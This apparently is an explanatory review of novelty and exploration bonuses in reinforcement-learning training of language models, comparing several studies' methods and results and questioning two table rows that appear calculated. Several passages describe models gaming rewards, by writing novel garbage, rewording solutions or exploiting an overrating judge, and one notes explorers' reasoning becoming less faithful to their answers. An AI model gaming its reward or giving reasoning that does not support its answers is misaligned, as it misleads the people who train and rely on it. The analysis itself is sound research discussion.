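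| Measure | Comparison | Does it fade over training? | Do wrong answers earn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare final answers | All earlier answers to the problem | Yes, as 1/√N for each answer | Yes |
| Leverage score | Answers in the current group | No | Yes |
| Embedding distance | The current group and a few recent correct answers | Only if the answers become alike | No |
| RND on hidden states | Everything the predictor has trained on | Yes, until the designer resets the networks | No |

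A leverage score can stay high indefinitely. Even if a model has used the same two methods a thousand times, the rarer method in the current group still earns a large bonus. The score is therefore unsuitable for finding methods the model has never used, but reasonable for keeping the final model's answers varied. Tuyls and colleagues trained a model of 7 billion parameters this way on three mathematics tests. Ordinary GRPO left the model worse than it was before training at large k, where k is the number of answers sampled per problem. The bonus prevented that loss, but sometimes made results slightly worse at low k. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, 80 answers from the model trained with the bonus were as likely to include a correct one as 256 from the model trained with GRPO alone.

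### Rewarding wrong answers

Song and colleagues' bonus for rare answers helped their models solve more training problems, but didn't consistently improve results on new ones. The checker always gives the same verdict on an answer, so one failure is enough to rule it out, as with the dead arm in the two-arm game. But the model still earns a bonus for repeating it. Song and colleagues suspect that these repeated wrong answers harmed the model's performance on other problems.

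Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer receives a bonus of 0.5 the first time, nothing the fourth time and −0.25 the sixteenth time. This discourages the model from repeating an answer it has often given. The bonus was switched off when every answer in a group was correct, because it would have penalised the model for repeating the right answer. This version improved results on new problems in most settings.

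They also tried a penalty for repeating an answer within the current group, regardless of what the model had written in earlier groups. Models with this penalty solved fewer problems during training than models with the corrected count, but their answers were more varied at the end. On unsolved problems they gave 5.4 different answers in a group of eight, compared with 4.9 for the corrected count and 4.8 for ordinary GRPO. A model can avoid this penalty by giving the same set of eight different wrong answers every time, so the penalty preserves variety without ensuring that the model tries anything new.

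Hu and colleagues and Punjwani and Goldblum avoided the problem by giving the bonus only to correct answers. Punjwani and Goldblum also tried rewarding all answers, and found that training became unstable because the model could raise its reward by writing novel garbage. In their final version, the reward is

reward = ±1 for correctness + β × novelty (correct answers only) − penalty for excessive length

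The length penalty is at most 1, so a correct answer always scores at least 0 and a wrong one at most −1. The model therefore can't gain by replacing a correct answer with a novel wrong one, however large β is. With β = 0.5 and a novelty of 0.8, a correct answer of normal length scores 1.4.

This restriction removes much of the original purpose of an exploration bonus. On a problem that the model has never solved, no answer receives the bonus, so the bonus can't guide the model towards its first success. It can only encourage different ways of solving problems that the model already solves. This variety may help with harder problems if it carries over to them, as the loss of variety seems to.

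Hu and colleagues used a separate method for problems on which all of the model's attempts had failed. From the beginnings of those attempts, they chose the one where the model had been most certain of its tokens and had the model continue from there. In a test on 600 such beginnings, certainty was only weakly related to eventual success, but it was the best of the 21 indicators tested, some of which used the correct answer.

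### An explorer that never becomes the final model

Punjwani and Goldblum went further and kept the bonus away from the final model altogether. They argue that the task reward can't detect damage outside the subject it tests. A model could forget most of Wikipedia and still earn full marks in mathematics. Their method has five steps:

1. Copy the starting model and train the copy, called the *explorer*, on correctness plus the RND bonus.
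2. Keep only those of its answers that are correct, finish within a length limit and contain no repetitive loops. For each problem, keep the shortest, up to 500 answers in all.
3. Train another copy of the starting model, the *student*, to imitate these answers.
4. Train the student further by reinforcement learning on correctness alone.
5. Discard the explorer and repeat with new problems, using the student as the new starting model.

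The exploring policies in games passed on all their experience, including failures, whereas the student here is trained only on filtered successes. In later rounds, the student also becomes the starting point for the next explorer, so each round of exploration begins from a better model.

Over four rounds, the bonus weight fell from 0.75 to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25. The RND networks restarted in every round, so the bonus became large again while its weight declined. In a test with one explorer per round, this schedule did better than a constant weight of 0.5 in every round. The schedule's weights averaged 0.46, so the improvement probably came more from their order than from the smaller total.

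The procedure used 300 updates of 64 answers each, 200 for explorers and 100 for students. Running several explorers in parallel and pooling their answers also helped, though adding rounds raised pass@1 more. The gains levelled off at about three explorers and four rounds. With those settings, each explorer trains for only 16 or 17 updates before the designer discards it.

The comparison method was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster and avoids groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. The table gives average percentage scores on five mathematics tests.

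| Training | Qwen3-1.7B pass@1 | pass@64 | Qwen3-4B pass@1 | pass@64 | Ministral-3-3B pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.42 | 73.82 | 61.06 | 79.86 | 27.95 | 56.50 |
| DAPO | 45.63 | 74.64 | 62.58 | 81.14 | 29.63 | 60.12 |
| DAPO, four times as long | 47.28 | 76.24 | 63.64 | 82.82 | 30.90 | 62.36 |
| DAPO with the bonus added directly | 45.08 | 74.43 | 62.20 | 80.82 | 29.21 | 59.22 |
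| Explorer and student, one round | 48.93 | 77.83 | 64.69 | 84.50 | 32.16 | 64.59 |
| Explorers and students, full method | 51.81 | 83.04 | 66.50 | 87.63 | 34.76 | 72.56 |

On Qwen3-1.7B, the full method raised pass@1 by 6.2 points and pass@64 by 8.4 points over DAPO. The student was more accurate and more varied, while the direct bonus appears to have slightly lowered both scores.

### Two rows that look calculated

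The scores for the direct bonus fit a formula, which measured scores should not do. In the paper's full table, each of the method's 21 scores (three models at seven values of k) equals three quarters of the DAPO score plus one quarter of the starting model's score, to within 0.01 points. For Qwen3-1.7B at k = 1, for example, 0.75 × 45.63 + 0.25 × 43.42 = 45.08.

The row for longer training has a similar pattern. All 21 of its scores lie halfway between the scores for DAPO and for one round of the explorer-and-student method, again to within 0.01 points. Separate training runs would almost never produce either pattern, so both rows appear to have been calculated from other rows.

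Until someone explains the pattern or repeats the runs, these rows can't show how much a direct bonus hurts or whether its scores would catch up with longer training. Punjwani and Goldblum also report that the direct bonus lowered mathematics scores in three runs with different random seeds, so the rows may still be right that it hurts. The comparison between DAPO and the full method doesn't rely on these two rows, but errors in part of a table are a reason for caution about the rest.

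### Damage outside mathematics

Punjwani and Goldblum also tested knowledge, logical reasoning and the ability to follow instructions. The model with the direct bonus scored below the starting model on these tests, though it had improved at mathematics. The student avoided these drops. Punjwani and Goldblum describe the drops as modest and expect larger ones in longer training, but they didn't test that.

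The bonus may not be the only cause. The model with the direct bonus went through 300 reinforcement-learning updates, while the students went through 100 in total, at a fifth of the learning rate. The students also trained on the filtered answers, but their shorter reinforcement learning gave them less opportunity to drift from their starting point. Comparing DAPO with and without the bonus is a fairer way to isolate its effect.

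The bonus also tended to make the explorers' written reasoning less faithful, meaning that it supported their final answers less often. The effect was mild by the last round, and the students mostly didn't inherit it.

The student still learns from the explorer's answers, so too large a bonus for the explorer can leave the student with less varied answers than ordinary training would. With a bonus weight of 0.5, explorers gave 12.6 different final answers per problem on AIME 2024 and their students gave 9.9, compared with 8.5 for ordinary training with DAPO. With a weight of 2, explorers gave 23.6 but their students gave only 7.9.

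### How much the novelty bonus contributes

The explorer-and-student method changes several things at once, and some of them could help without any bonus. For example, other researchers have improved models by training them on their own filtered answers. In this method, both the filter and the final reinforcement learning were needed to beat DAPO on AIME 2024. The one-round version scored 52.8%, and removing either step lowered its score to 49.8%, slightly below DAPO's 50.1%.

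None of the paper's tables includes an explorer with a bonus weight of zero, so the benefit of novelty can't be separated from that of filtering and imitation. The type of bonus made some difference. On Qwen3-1.7B, the one-round method averaged 48.9% with RND, 48.1% with a version of Tuyls and colleagues' score and 47.4% with distance from recent correct answers. All three beat DAPO's 45.6%, which could mean that any reasonable bonus works, or that much of the gain comes from the rest of the procedure.

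### A bonus that stays on throughout training

Hu and colleagues' results count against the idea that the final model must be trained without a bonus. They applied their novelty bonus directly to the model they were training, at every step and at a constant weight. They also used Qwen3-1.7B, though with different settings and a partly different set of tests. Ordinary GRPO averaged 47.1% at pass@1 and 66.4% at pass@16. The novelty bonus alone raised these scores to 51.1% and 70.6%, and adding the method for unsolved problems raised them to 52.0% and 73.2%. On a second model, the full method's gains were smaller, at 1.0 and 2.6 points.

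Hu and colleagues may have succeeded partly because of where they added the bonus. GRPO divides rewards by the standard deviation of the group, which can exaggerate small bonuses when all the answers are correct. Suppose six correct answers earn bonuses of 0.01 to 0.06. Adding the bonuses before the division gives the most novel answer a score of 1.46, as if it were much better than the others. Changing the bonus weight makes no difference, because it scales the standard deviation and the differences between bonuses equally. Hu and colleagues add the bonus after the division, so with a weight of 1 the same answer scores only 0.06.

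Results still depended strongly on the weight. The table shows averages with the method for unsolved problems switched on.

| Bonus weight | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| 0.5 | 48.2 | 68.2 |
| 1 | 52.0 | 73.2 |
| 5 | 41.6 | 60.9 |

The model did worse with a bonus weight of 5 than with ordinary GRPO, even though only correct answers earned the bonus. This restriction prevents training from rewarding wrong answers for their novelty, but novelty can still largely determine which correct answers training favors, and an unusual method may be less reliable on the next problem.

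The measure of novelty also mattered. When Hu and colleagues counted new four-token phrases instead of comparing meanings, pass@1 fell by only 1 point but pass@16 fell by 5. A model can produce new phrases by rewording the same solution, which doesn't help it solve more problems. Punjwani and Goldblum reached a similar conclusion because their student models became more accurate over the rounds even as their wording became less varied.

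Hu and colleagues showed that a direct bonus can improve the final model's accuracy on the task it is trained for. They evaluated only mathematics, so their results don't show whether a constant bonus damaged other abilities. They also didn't test whether fading the bonus near the end of training would have improved accuracy further.

### Agents that search and see

A language model that uses tools has an environment to explore, so novelty is easier to define. Zhai and colleagues gave one version of their search agent a bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the current batch had retrieved. On questions that needed two linked searches, this version reached 78% at pass@64, compared with 81% for the agent without a bonus.

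This result is weak evidence against the bonus. A conflict over computing resources stopped the run with the bonus after 700 of 1,000 steps. The agent without a bonus had reached only 78% at step 850, so the bonus may have made no difference or even helped. The researchers call the result indicative and conclude only that the agent didn't need a bonus to solve new questions. They also point out that the untrained model already tried about 40 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts, which left little for a novelty bonus to add.

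Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *WHAT YOU THINK IS WHAT YOU SEE*, worked with a model that takes images and text as input. Before each action in a puzzle or a simulated room, the agent writes a prediction of what it will see. A small network, the *projector*, converts this prediction into the form that the image encoder uses. The bonus is the distance between the converted prediction and the encoding of what the agent sees next.

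Here the bonus faded too early. The projector quickly learned to match the broad features of the images, so the error became small while the agent still had much to learn. Li and colleagues call this "curiosity drain". They remedy it by resetting the projector to random values whenever the error stops changing for a while. The bonus then jumps back up, and the agent revisits familiar situations.

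Resetting the projector helped in practice. Success rates tended to rise after resets, and in two tasks agents without resets did worse late in training. Resets still carry a risk, because the bonus then measures what the projector has yet to learn, while the agent keeps what it has already learned. The bonus could therefore send the agent back to places where there is nothing left to learn. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the full method raised success from 61% to 74% when the agent had only a sparse task reward, and from 79% to 85% when a language model also judged and rewarded the agent's reasoning.

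Bonus weights between 0.1 and 0.3 worked best, and a weight of 0.5 distracted the agent from the task. The designer has to check both the projector setting, which can make the bonus fade too early, and the weight, which can make it too strong.

### Small models, short runs and checkable answers

The trained models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Researchers at Meta and Microsoft carried out two of the studies, but they used small, openly available models, so their results aren't evidence of what either company does with its largest ones. The Qwen3 models that Punjwani and Goldblum used had already learned from larger models trained by reinforcement learning, so much of the useful exploration may have happened before the trial began. Before the trial, Qwen3-1.7B could solve 74% of the test problems when given 64 attempts at each (pass@64).

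The runs were also short. Punjwani and Goldblum's full procedure used 19,200 answers to about 1,200 problems. That is enough to show a difference in accuracy, but not whether damage from a direct bonus keeps growing, levels off or disappears when the bonus ends. Short runs may also favour bonuses that bring out methods the model can already use, since there is little time to learn new ones.

Exploration bonuses are easier to use in mathematics, where a program can reject wrong answers. Creative writing has no such filter, and a model may learn to exploit whatever judge replaces it. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, addressed this by changing the task reward during training. They used a copy of the starting model to compare pairs of texts and added a new criterion every 100 steps. Output stayed varied and continued to improve past 1,000 steps, while methods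 with fixed criteria levelled off within a few hundred. Adding a novelty bonus is riskier with an unreliable judge than with a mathematics checker, because a strange text that the judge overrates could earn both rewards.

Designers still lack a direct comparison between fading a bonus and separating it, even in mathematics. Punjwani and Goldblum lowered the bonus's weight only for their explorers and kept the direct bonus constant. A direct bonus that fell to zero before training ended would need no second model, and the remaining training on correctness alone could repair some of the damage to performance in mathematics. By their argument, though, that training couldn't be relied on to restore knowledge that the mathematics reward never tests.
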